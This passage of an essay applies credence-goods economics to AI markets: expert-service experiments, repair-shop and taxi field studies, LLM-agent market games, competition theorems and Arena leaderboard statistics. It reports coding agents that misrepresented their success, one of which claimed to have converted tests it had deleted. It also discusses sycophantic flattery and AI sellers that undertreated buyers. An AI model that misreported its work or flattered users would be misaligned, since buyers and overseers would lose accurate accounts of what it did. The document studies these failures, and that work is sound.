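| Liability | 82% | – | 7.77 | 84% |
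| Liability, reputation and competition | 98% | – | 5.24 | 96% |

Liability made by far the biggest difference. Competition lowered prices and attracted more buyers, but didn't stop sellers from undertreating them. Reputation by itself also attracted more buyers without improving their treatment, and Dulleck and colleagues suggest that it may have made people too trusting. In all four markets without liability or verifiability, the average buyer earned less than the 1.6 they would have received for staying out.

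The game had a known last round, which may make it an unfair test of reputation, since real firms don't announce their last day of business. A seller has no reason to behave well in round 16. Buyers expect this, so she has no reason to protect her reputation in round 15 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. However, when buyers could also choose among sellers, theory allowed for buyers to keep returning to sellers who treated them well, achieving nearly all the possible gains for most of the game. The students achieved 14% of the possible gains.

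Not all sellers were selfish. In the market with no rules, 27% provided the right treatment in every round. But buyers met each seller too rarely, and learned too little each time, for those sellers to take over the market.

In theory, verifiability should have worked as well as liability. If a seller charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, she earns 1 either way and has no reason to lie. But in the basic market with verifiability, only about 4% of posted prices gave sellers the same profit on both treatments, and even then sellers often gave expensive treatments to buyers who didn't need them. In follow-up work, the same economists attributed this overtreatment partly to sellers' dislike of earning less than the buyer. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, the seller earns 2 from either treatment, but a buyer with a small problem gains 6 from the cheap one and only 2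 from the expensive one.

Among the markets without liability, the strongest evidence for optimism comes from combining verifiability, reputation and competition. This cut undertreatment from 60% to 36% compared with verifiability alone, but overtreatment rose from 5% to 19%. That is roughly what we would expect if buyers punish only what they can see. Buyers can tell they were undertreated because the problem remains, but overtreatment solves the problem, so they see no reason to complain. In the basic markets without liability, 57% of buyers traded again in the round after a successful treatment, compared with 32% after undertreatment.

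### What liability requires

Liability works here because it guarantees that the treatment will solve the problem, so buyers don't need to judge sellers. But the experimenters enforced this rule perfectly and at no cost, which a court can't do. Dulleck and colleagues give the example of pain, which a patient feels but can't easily prove. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that a repaired car may break down weeks later for an unrelated reason.

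Liability can still cover more work than buyers can check themselves, although buyers won't sue unless they suspect a problem. A court can spend months on a single case, call experts and demand the vendor's records, while a manager has perhaps an hour before the renewal is due. If an AI system deletes a customer database, a court can probably establish what happened, but it will have more trouble deciding whether a marketing plan was as good as it should have been.

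Liability can also encourage overtreatment. In the experiment, sellers always knew which problem a buyer had, but a real doctor may be unsure and order an extra procedure to avoid a lawsuit. The vendor of the complaints assistant might likewise protect itself by sending every letter to the expensive model, and the firm would pay more.

### Garages, computer shops and public reviews

Buyers in the experiment remembered how a seller had treated them but couldn't find out how she had treated anyone else, so the result doesn't show whether public reviews work. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, a later laboratory experiment found that publishing sellers' past behaviour did not necessarily reduce fraud. Fraud was more common when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed, possibly because a good reputation is worth less when it earns a smaller profit.

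Their review also describes a field study of car repairs by Henry Schneider (2012). An undercover customer told some garages that he was new in town and looking for a reliable mechanic, and told others that he was about to move away. More than half of the repairs were unnecessary. The prospect of repeat business had no detectable effect on the repairs, but it cut the average diagnosis fee by about 37%. A customer can compare diagnosis fees between garages, so the mechanics seem to have competed on the part of the service he could judge.

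Online reviews look more promising. For *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023), Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter took laptops to 58 Berlin repair shops that each had at least three reviews. They had loosened the memory modules in each laptop, a fault a technician can spot and fix almost immediately. Shops with ratings above the median charged €43.48 on average, and the others charged €59.52 for the same job.

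The difference is only just significant in a one-sided test for lower prices at better-rated shops, but similar results from an earlier round in other German cities make it more credible. On the review site Yelp, positive reviews were associated with lower prices if the site's software classed them as trustworthy, and with higher prices if Yelp didn't recommend them.

Reviewers mostly wrote about whether the staff were friendly and the repair had worked, and less often about price. Their ratings helped predict whether a shop cheated customers, even though the reviewers couldn't see this themselves, apparently because friendly, competent shops also tended to be honest. This is good evidence for the optimists, because it suggests that reviews can help buyers judge the hidden part of a service if they measure something that goes along with it.

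What holds for repair shops may not hold for AI. A repair shop can't easily become friendlier without hiring different people, but a developer can adjust a model's manner separately from its accuracy. When Naveed and Fain changed only a model's instructions, the versions that scored worse on accuracy under pressure got higher satisfaction ratings. Public votes on AI models could have the same weakness if voters reward a pleasant manner.

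The Berlin study also can't show that reviews made anyone more honest, because shops that were already honest may have earned better ratings. Those ratings would still help customers who read reviews, but they wouldn't protect customers who don't.

### Do sellers cheat more when buyers know less?

Several field studies suggest that sellers treat customers worse when the customers seem to know less. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe 348 taxi rides in Athens in which researchers posed as locals, Greeks from elsewhere or foreigners. Drivers took passengers who didn't know the city on detours about twice as long as those for locals. Overcharging rose from 6% to 22% when passengers also seemed unfamiliar with the fares. Life insurance agents in India gave better advice to customers who appeared to understand insurance. In a Swiss study cited by Dulleck and colleagues, the average person was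 a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

But a little knowledge doesn't always help customers. In the earlier round of the laptop experiment, Kerschbamer and colleagues had customers email some shops a guess about the fault, based on an internet search.

| What the customer wrote | Average price |
|---|---|
| No guess | €38.21 |
| Correct guess (memory) | €44.85 |
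| Wrong guess (main board) | €84.50 |

A correct guess didn't reduce the price, and a wrong one raised it considerably. One bill of €450 inflates the figure for wrong guesses, which falls to €67.10 without it. The higher price probably wasn't for extra work, since 26 of 30 shops in a later survey said that a wrong guess would not, or would probably not, make the repair take longer. Some shops seem to have gone along with the customer's mistake because they could charge more, much as a sycophantic chatbot agrees with users because people rate agreement highly.

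This affects whether AI will help buyers keep up. A customer who asks a chatbot about a strange noise in her car may arrive at the garage with a confident wrong answer. She would do better not to tell the mechanic that answer and to use it to check the bill.

All these studies vary what the buyer knows, or seems to know. None makes the seller more skilled while the buyer stays the same, which is what happens when a firm upgrades its AI. The taxi passenger result is therefore closer to Wang's finding that better judges were harder to fool than to evidence that better models fool people more. A German study of garages, cited in a 2024 paper discussed below, found that more competent garages were less likely to provide poor service, which hints that a seller's skill is good for customers.

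The field studies do support a less direct version of the pessimists' argument, because buyers tend to give better models harder jobs, which buyers are less able to judge. A manager who starts using AI for tax planning is like an Athenian taking a taxi in Rome. She knows as much as before, but sellers can take advantage of her more easily.

### Markets run by language models

Two recent studies put language models into Dulleck and colleagues' market. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in markets without repeat business. When Claude played both buyers and sellers and no liability rule applied, no trades took place. Human buyers generally gained less from the market when the sellers were Claude than when they were human, while the AI sellers earned more than human sellers.

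Erlei also let human sellers delegate their decisions to a model. Most did, particularly when they could choose its objective. The two most popular objectives were maximising the seller's own earnings and maximising the combined earnings of seller and buyer. Undertreating would work against the second objective, because solving a big problem produces a combined gain of 10 − 6 = 4, while the cheap treatment produces a combined loss of 2, whatever the price. Buyers who know that the seller's model has this objective can safely pay 5, as they can under liability.

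When buyers could see the models' objectives, sellers who had chosen a generous objective took business from both selfish models and human sellers, and the market outperformed the all-human market. The gain disappeared when the objectives were hidden. So sellers can compete on honesty if buyers can recognise it, and software may let buyers do that in a way that a mechanic's promise doesn't.

The buyers could trust the disclosure because Erlei controlled the experiment. A real provider, even one acting in good faith, can publish an objective that its model doesn't follow. For example, OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update. Disclosure would help buyers much more if an outsider checked that the model behaves as described.

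In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play all the buyers and sellers. The table compares undertreatment over 16 rounds with the results for students. Buyers could choose among sellers in every case.

| Sellers | Without reputation | With private reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 99.8% | 86.7% |
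| GPT-5.1, told to maximise own earnings | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise combined earnings | 6.4% | 3.4% |

The AI buyers did little to discipline the sellers. They responded to how high prices were but not to the incentives those prices gave sellers. In single-round markets with verifiability, for instance, sellers with no stated objective charged an average of 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. Their profit was 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, so a buyer should have expected to receive the cheap one and gain only 1 on average. Every buyer accepted. Selfish sellers charged 5 and 9, which gave them the same profit on both treatments. Honest service at those prices would have been worth 3 to the buyer, but nobody bought. Refusing may have been prudent, since nothing forced those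 sellers to be honest, but accepting the prices of 4 and 7 was a mistake.

Erlei and Meub report that private reputation hurt buyers who faced selfish sellers, cutting their total income from $160 to $55 per market, and helped buyers who faced sellers with no stated objective. The first result is probably misleading. Selfish sellers undertreated everyone in both conditions, so reputation can't have changed the treatment. The reported prices and earnings imply that about 69% of trades without reputation involved a small problem, which the cheap treatment solves, compared with 48% of trades with reputation and the 50% intended in the design. Buyers in markets without reputation seem to have earned more mainly because they had easier problems. A similar imbalance probably explains much of the apparent benefit when sellers had no stated objective. The undertreatment rates are better evidence,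 and they suggest that reputation had a small effect at most.

This matters for firms that plan to let AI agents do their buying, because an agent that shops on price may reward the seller who cuts the most corners. But GPT-5.1 is only one model, no longer a recent one, and the researchers told it to play a participant in a game. Neither study compares successive generations of models, so neither shows whether AI buyers are getting better at choosing sellers or whether AI sellers are becoming more likely to cheat.

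Reputation can even discourage improvements. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with human participants, in which sellers had different levels of diagnostic skill that buyers couldn't observe. Skilled sellers diagnosed problems correctly 75% of the time and unskilled ones 50%. Both could rent a decision aid that raised their accuracy to as much as 90%. When buyers could recognise sellers from one round to the next, skilled sellers were much less likely than unskilled ones to rent it. A second experiment traced this to skilled sellers who thought buyers would take the aid as a sign of low ability. An AI company might similarly hesitate to have its product refer hard questions to a human expert if customers see a referral as a weakness.

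### How far an AI provider resembles a garage

An AI provider has more to lose than a garage does. A mechanic who cheats a tourist risks one customer, but a provider serves millions of people with the same few models, and one well-documented failure can worry them all. Outsiders can also test an AI product far more easily than a repair shop. Kerschbamer and colleagues needed identical laptops and people to carry them to each shop, while a tester can send an AI product the same planted problem a thousand times in an afternoon and publish the results.

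Second opinions are also cheaper. In laboratory markets that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, being able to consult another seller reduced overtreatment, and one experiment found that the market became more efficient as consulting got cheaper. The field evidence is weaker. Swiss dentists recommended unnecessary treatment to 29% of patients in one group and to 27% of those who said they were waiting for an online second opinion. A patient with toothache may not wait, but a manager can give the same letters to a rival's model within minutes. The main risk is that two models trained on similar material make the same mistake.

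Another difference that favours the pessimists is that the person who chooses an AI product at work is usually spending the firm's money. A manager may look less closely at her employer's software than at her own car. In an Austrian experiment, computer repair bills rose by more than 80% when the customer mentioned that insurance would pay.

An AI product also reports on its own work. In Dulleck and colleagues' experiment, sellers couldn't talk to buyers, and buyers saw at once from their earnings if their problem remained unsolved. A mechanic can talk to customers, but they can still check whether the car starts. The complaints assistant can describe an unsolved complaint as settled, and the manager may believe it. Undertreatment then becomes as hard to see as overtreatment, and buyers who would have left after a bad result stay.

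The Athens taxi drivers treated passengers differently depending on how much each seemed to know, and a chatbot can pick up similar clues from how a question is phrased. A tester who writes like an expert might therefore get better service than an ordinary customer. Outside testers should also send the same problems in a novice's words, and compare what the product says it did with what it actually did.

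## Public rankings and competition between providers

In Dulleck and colleagues' experiment, every seller could gain from the same trick, and competition did not stop them from using it. AI companies may differ more in what they want from their customers. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that if the companies' biases differ in the right way, a user can do nearly as well with competing companies as with a provider that wanted only what was best for her.

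### The doctor and the drug companies

One of their examples is a doctor who consults AI models about a patient. The models have information she lacks, but each belongs to a drug company that wants the patient to recover and also wants her to prescribe its own drug. Each company first sets how its model will answer, much as a developer does by training a model. The doctor then learns how the models behave, consults them and picks a treatment. Each company gains or loses depending on her choice. The theorem is about equilibria of this game, in which no company could do better by changing only its own model.

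It requires the user's interest to be close to a weighted mix of the providers' interests:

user's interest ≈ w₁ × (provider 1's interest) + w₂ × (provider 2's interest) + … + a constant

The weights must be nonnegative and add up to 1. The largest approximation error, over all possible user actions and states of the world, is ε.

Suppose two companies each value the patient's outcome, plus 0.4 if the doctor prescribes their drug. Neither company is a reliable adviser, but their biases cancel, because averaging their values equally gives the patient's outcome plus 0.2, whichever company's drug she prescribes. The constant accounts for the 0.2, so ε is zero.

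If the doctor were doing worse than she would with honest advice, either company could offer an honest model and she would switch to it. In equilibrium neither company wants to do this, so both must like the present arrangement at least as much as the one in which she gets honest advice. The doctor's interest is the weighted mix of the companies' interests, so she must also do at least as well under the present arrangement, which contradicts the assumption that she was doing worse.

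Collina and colleagues prove three versions of the result. In the first, the user consults all the models before each decision. If a perfectly loyal model could teach her the best action, then in every equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than she would with that model. The second version allows for a less shrewd user, who reports her beliefs honestly and usually picks the option that looks best. In the third, she evaluates the providers and then uses only the one that serves her best, as a firm does when it picks a vendor. She again loses at most 2ε, whether or not a perfectly loyal model could have taught her the best action.

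The second guarantee is very loose. It also requires long conversations and a particular kind of overlap between the user's information and the models'. If the user has two options and accepts a 10% chance of failure, the formula gives a worst-case figure of about 60 trillion exchanges to bring the error in her estimates below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real conversations might need far fewer.

Collina and colleagues also checked whether useful mixes exist. They wrote 100 variations of an instruction to rate films like an average viewer, had a language model follow each one, and compared the results with real people's ratings. The best weighted mix had 71% less squared error than the best single version. But a simple average of all the versions did worse than the best single one, which suggests that the versions shared some errors.

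### When every provider has the same bias

The paper doesn't work through the case of a bias that all providers share, but the result follows from its condition. Suppose that every provider gains when people are more impressed with AI than they should be, because impressed people buy more of it. Provider i's interest is then

u + bᵢ × m

where u is the user's interest, m is how far flattery leads her to buy too much AI, from 0 to 1, and every bᵢ is positive. Any weighted mix of such providers is

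u + (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …) × m

The term in brackets is an average of positive numbers, so no choice of weights removes m. The drug companies' biases cancelled because each company's sale was a lost sale for the other, but here every provider wants the user to err in the same direction.

How much the user can lose depends on the least biased provider. If three providers have biases of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the best mix puts all the weight on the first. The error ε is then 0.05 and the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.1. Adding ten more providers with a bias of 0.2 wouldn't lower that limit, but adding one with no bias would lower it to zero. In the third version of the game, competition reduces flattery only to the level that the least biased provider wants.

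Each AI company wants buyers to choose it over its rivals, and these opposing biases can cancel out, as the drug companies' can. But the companies all want people to use AI, even for work people could do better themselves, so competition between them can't cancel that bias. In the earlier worked example, likewise, buyers ranked the products correctly but paid for a service they would have been better off without.

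Real providers may well share biases, because they learn what people like from similar data and similar judges. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, vaguer or more flattering, then asked people and AI judges which version they preferred. The AI judges, which came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, chose the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Companies that train on such judgments could all end up with models that favor flattery, even though their customers don't.

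The people in that study were judging answers to someone else's question, so they had less reason to enjoy the flattery. The AI judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and their preferences are not the same as the products' behaviour. The researchers also reduced the bias by retraining scoring models on examples that penalised the five traits, which cut the average gap between the models' preferences and people's from 20.5 points to 10.0. If one company did this thoroughly and buyers could tell, the theorem implies that the others would have to follow.

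### Knowing which provider serves you best

The third version of the theorem sounds most like a real purchase, but it assumes that the user can accurately measure how well each provider serves her. Whether real buyers can do this is in dispute.

The theorem can hold despite some mismeasurement. Suppose persuasion can raise the user's verdict on a provider by anything from 0 to E. She would still leave a provider whose service fell short of a loyal one's by more than E, because persuasion could not make up the difference. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so her loss is at most 2ε or E, whichever is larger. In the earlier worked example, E was (1 − c) × m, or 0.09.

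Competition protects slightly gullible buyers fairly well but very gullible ones badly. The protection will weaken if E rises as models become more capable, and strengthen if better tests lower E. The theorem can't show which will happen, because it takes the buyer's ability to judge as given.

Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their user draws correct conclusions from everything she learns, and they want future work to avoid relying on "computationally implausible behavior". Their second version, with a less shrewd user, still assumes correct reasoning. She sometimes picks the wrong option at random, but her beliefs are sound, and her mistakes don't favor whoever flatters her most.

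### Many users

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the third version to many users with different interests. If providers can tailor a model to each user, they compete for each user separately. Every user then gets close to what a loyal provider could offer using the information that all providers have. For this to work, each provider's interest must divide into parts that each concern one user, and each user's interest must be close to a mix of the parts that concern her.

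That condition isn't enough when a provider has to offer everyone the same model. The paper constructs an equilibrium in which the models tell users essentially nothing useful. A provider may withhold information from everyone because it dislikes what a few users would do with it. The guarantee can be restored with some further assumptions and a stricter condition, that the interests of some of the providers are mixes of the users' interests. Even then, one new user with unusual interests can break the guarantee for everyone, which doesn't happen with tailored models.

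Tailoring a chatbot to what it remembers about a user is good for her if she can judge the chatbot herself. But it makes other people's judgment harder to rely on. Each user sees only the model tailored to her, so a reviewer tests a different model from the one she would get, and a company could serve reviewers well while flattering everyone else.

### Ten million votes

The best-known public ranking avoids the problem by showing all its visitors the same unnamed models. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, receives answers from two models and votes for the better answer before learning the models' names. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that people have cast more than 10 million votes.

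Arena turns the votes into scores much as chess federations do. If one model leads another by d points, its expected share of the votes between them, leaving out ties, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, published the rankings for 9 to 15 November 2026. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. The last two columns below are calculated from the scores, and the final column uses a sample-size formula explained later.

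| Ranking | First place | Tenth place | How often first beats tenth | Direct votes needed to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1526 | 1497 | 54% | about 1,500 |
| Front-end coding | 1838 | 1704 | 68% | about 80 |

Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking. Just below it, voters could barely distinguish several generations of Anthropic's models. Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.6, Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.7 scored between 1501 and 1504, although Opus 4.6 is much older than Fable 5.1, which is one of the two best models on Epoch's office tasks. In September, IT Home reported that the whole top ten was within about 15 points. No OpenAI model made the text top ten in November, even though GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of Epoch's hardest mathematics problems two months before.

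Voters still distinguish between models in front-end coding (building the part of a website or app that users see). Claude Fable 5.2 led Fable 5.1 by 96 points, enough to win about 63% of the time. Arena suggests requests such as a landing page, a dashboard or a browser game, and visitors can click through the result. So the votes are most informative where buyers can see what they are getting, as optimists would expect. But buyers can see a result without being able to check whether it is correct. For example, the website that a model built for Epoch contained wrong predictions but might have done well on Arena.

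Scores in the text ranking may be close because the models are now about equally good at what people casually ask a chatbot. Mowshowitz's view that Fable 5.2 is no great improvement for everyday purposes supports this. Or some models may be better in ways that a voter can't see in a minute. Either way, small differences in manner now matter more. When ten models are within 29 points of one another, a friendly tone worth 10 points can move a model several places.

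### How many votes a small difference needs

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for the number of votes needed to have a 90% chance of detecting that people prefer one model:

votes ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the distance between the better model's win rate and 50%. A model that wins 56% of the time needs about 731 votes, and one that wins 55% needs roughly 1,000. Halving δ quadruples the number of votes needed. Lee found that even among pairs of models with at least 200 votes between them, 17.6% were within 10 percentage points of an even split. He warns that when a comparison has no clear winner, the reason is often that there were too few votes rather than that the models are equally good.

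By this rule, confirming Gemini 4 Carbon's four-point lead over Google's older Gemini 4 Argon would take about 79,000 direct votes. Arena also uses each model's results against other opponents. But Carbon had only 4,273 votes in total and a margin of error of 10 points, so IT Home treated the two as tied.

People don't always have a clear preference even when they can test the product. On a similar site where people could run code written by models, 41% of the comparisons Lee analysed were within 10 points of an even split, compared with 14.2% for a set of image comparisons.

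More votes average out voters' random mistakes but not the mistakes they share. If most voters prefer long answers, another million votes will measure that preference more precisely but won't correct for it.

### Private contestants

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, one of which had placed near the top of Arena's ranking. Voters had seen an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one people could download, so buyers who trusted the ranking were relying on results for a different model. The released version placed much lower when Arena tested it.

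Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this was part of a wider practice. They examined 2 million votes covering 243 models. Arena had let a few companies test many unnamed versions in private and publish only the scores they liked. Meta had tested 27 in one month before the Llama 4 release. The site did not require companies to release every version they tested or guarantee that the ranked version was the one on sale.

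A company that releases the highest-scoring of many versions can benefit from luck alone. Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and each score has a margin of error of 10 points, like Gemini 4 Carbon's. The highest score will be about 10 points too high on average, which would have lifted a model from seventh place to third in the November text ranking. New votes after the release would gradually remove that advantage. But if voters do like some versions more than others, the company has also selected the one that pleases them most, whether by being right or by being charming, and new votes would not remove that advantage.

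Companies can also train on what voters ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) had together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made of Arena-style requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

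The researchers interpret this as fitting the model to Arena rather than improving it in general. They may be right, but the win rate alone isn't enough to establish that. Arena's requests come from real people, and a model that learned to handle them might also be more useful to customers. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena and had complained that the site was showing one of them too rarely. They disclose this, and the counts of private versions don't depend on anyone's motives.

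They asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private testing, for example at three versions per company at a time. Constantin reports that by June 2026 Arena was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year from selling detailed performance analysis to AI developers and other firms. Its customers therefore include companies it ranks. The analysis draws on the same community of voters, so a developer who pays for it learns more about what voters like and can train for it, though this doesn't mean that anyone can buy a better place.

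### Correcting for length and style

Arena has tried to separate what an answer contains from how it looks. Its correction adds features such as length, headings, lists and bold text to the calculation of the scores. In simplified form, the chance that model A beats model B depends on

(A's score − B's score) + (weight of length × difference in length) + …

and so on for the other features. The software estimates the weights from the votes themselves, by finding how often longer or more heavily formatted answers win when the models are otherwise well matched.

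Suppose that a model wins 60% of its contests with a rival, which corresponds to a lead of 70 points. It also writes longer answers, and the votes as a whole show that a difference in length of this size would win 57% of the time between equal models. That is worth 49 points. The corrected lead is 21 points, and the model would be expected to win only 53% of the time if both wrote at the same length. (These figures are invented.)

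This correction is a sensible way to shrink m, the persuasion effect, but it can also remove quality. A longer answer may win because it includes a warning that the shorter one left out. The correction also covers only the traits someone chose to count. A program can easily count words and bullet points, but flattery, needless jargon and vagueness are harder to measure.

Correcting for one trait may move the competition to another. If length stops helping a model's ranking, a developer who keeps whichever version voters prefer will end up with another trait they like, perhaps a more confident tone. Arena could correct for that too, but only after noticing it. The published scores can't show whether the correction keeps up, because they include no separate measure of how good the answers were.

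### Testers who don't count votes

Other testers measure the work directly. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch's general capability index, which combines many tests with known answers, while Arena's text voters preferred Gemini 4 Carbon. Both lists can be right, because Epoch's measures success on hard problems and Arena's measures what people like in a chat. A firm that wants an assistant for difficult technical work would learn more from Epoch's.

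The two kinds of test give more similar results for agents, which carry out longer tasks. Arena ranks agents separately, using signals such as how often users praise or complain about them and how well they follow directions. Fable 5.2 also came first in this ranking, by a wide margin. This offers optimists some reassurance, because a ranking based partly on users' reactions and an index based on answer keys put the same model at or near the top.

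Testers can also look for problems that neither votes nor benchmark scores would reveal. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the research organisation Transluce searched 8,600 real coding sessions for agents that misreported their work, and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert. A user comparing that report with one that admitted the deletion would probably have preferred the report that didn't mention it.

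Someone who carefully checked 20 randomly chosen sessions would probably find no such case, so only a tester with thousands of sessions can reliably measure a rate this low. To help a buyer choose, the tester would also need to publish a separate rate for each product. Comparing the rates across several generations of models would show whether reports are becoming less honest, but not whether buyers are more easily deceived by them.

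Such testers also have limits. Providers may withhold part of the record of what an agent did, and developers can train for a published test. A tester can counter such training by using new, secret tasks, but buyers can't inspect those tasks and have to trust the tester.

### Whether customers leave

Rankings put pressure on a provider only if customers act on them. In the theorem, the user moves as soon as someone else serves her slightly better. If moving sets her back by k, in lost time, lost habits or anything else she minds, she stays until the apparent improvement exceeds k. Adjusting the proof in the same way as before limits her loss to the larger of 2ε and E + k. If E is 0.09 and k is 0.05, a provider could serve her up to 0.14 worse than a loyal rival and still keep her.

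Switching models is easy for some firms. On Arena's November list, Gemini 4 Carbon cost $2 per million input tokens, a fifth of the price of Claude Fable 5, and voters slightly preferred its text answers. A firm whose software can send requests to either model could try the cheaper one in an afternoon. Switching takes longer for a firm that has built its procedures around one assistant, and the firm has to test the new model on its own work.

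Individuals seem slow to switch models even when the alternative is in the same app. In the O'Reilly piece, Narayanan cited Sam Altman's figures for OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. About a year after these models first appeared, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used one on a given day. Narayanan thinks reasoning models could do many things that the ordinary models couldn't, and takes the figures as a sign that people's habits change more slowly than the technology.

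Many of those people may not have needed a slower model for everyday tasks such as planning dinner. Still, if paying customers could get better answers by choosing another model from a menu and few of them looked, reviewers will find it harder to persuade them to try a different company's product. The figures are from 2025 and cover only choices among one company's models, so they can't show how many customers would leave for a rival.

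Attachment to a model's manner can also discourage people from switching, even when the move would be easy. The people who complained about GPT-5's coldness could have learned to use it in minutes, but they missed the old personality. The experiments that changed only a model's instructions suggest that a rival can copy a warm manner fairly easily. It would have more trouble copying a year of remembered conversations.

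Warmth is also a reason not to assume that loyal customers are satisfied with the work. A company that makes its assistant more agreeable may raise both E, because people rate agreeable answers more highly, and k, because they grow fond of the assistant. Arena's anonymous voters don't form this attachment, because they use each model for only a single exchange. Their rankings may therefore identify a better product for customers who would rather keep the one they have.
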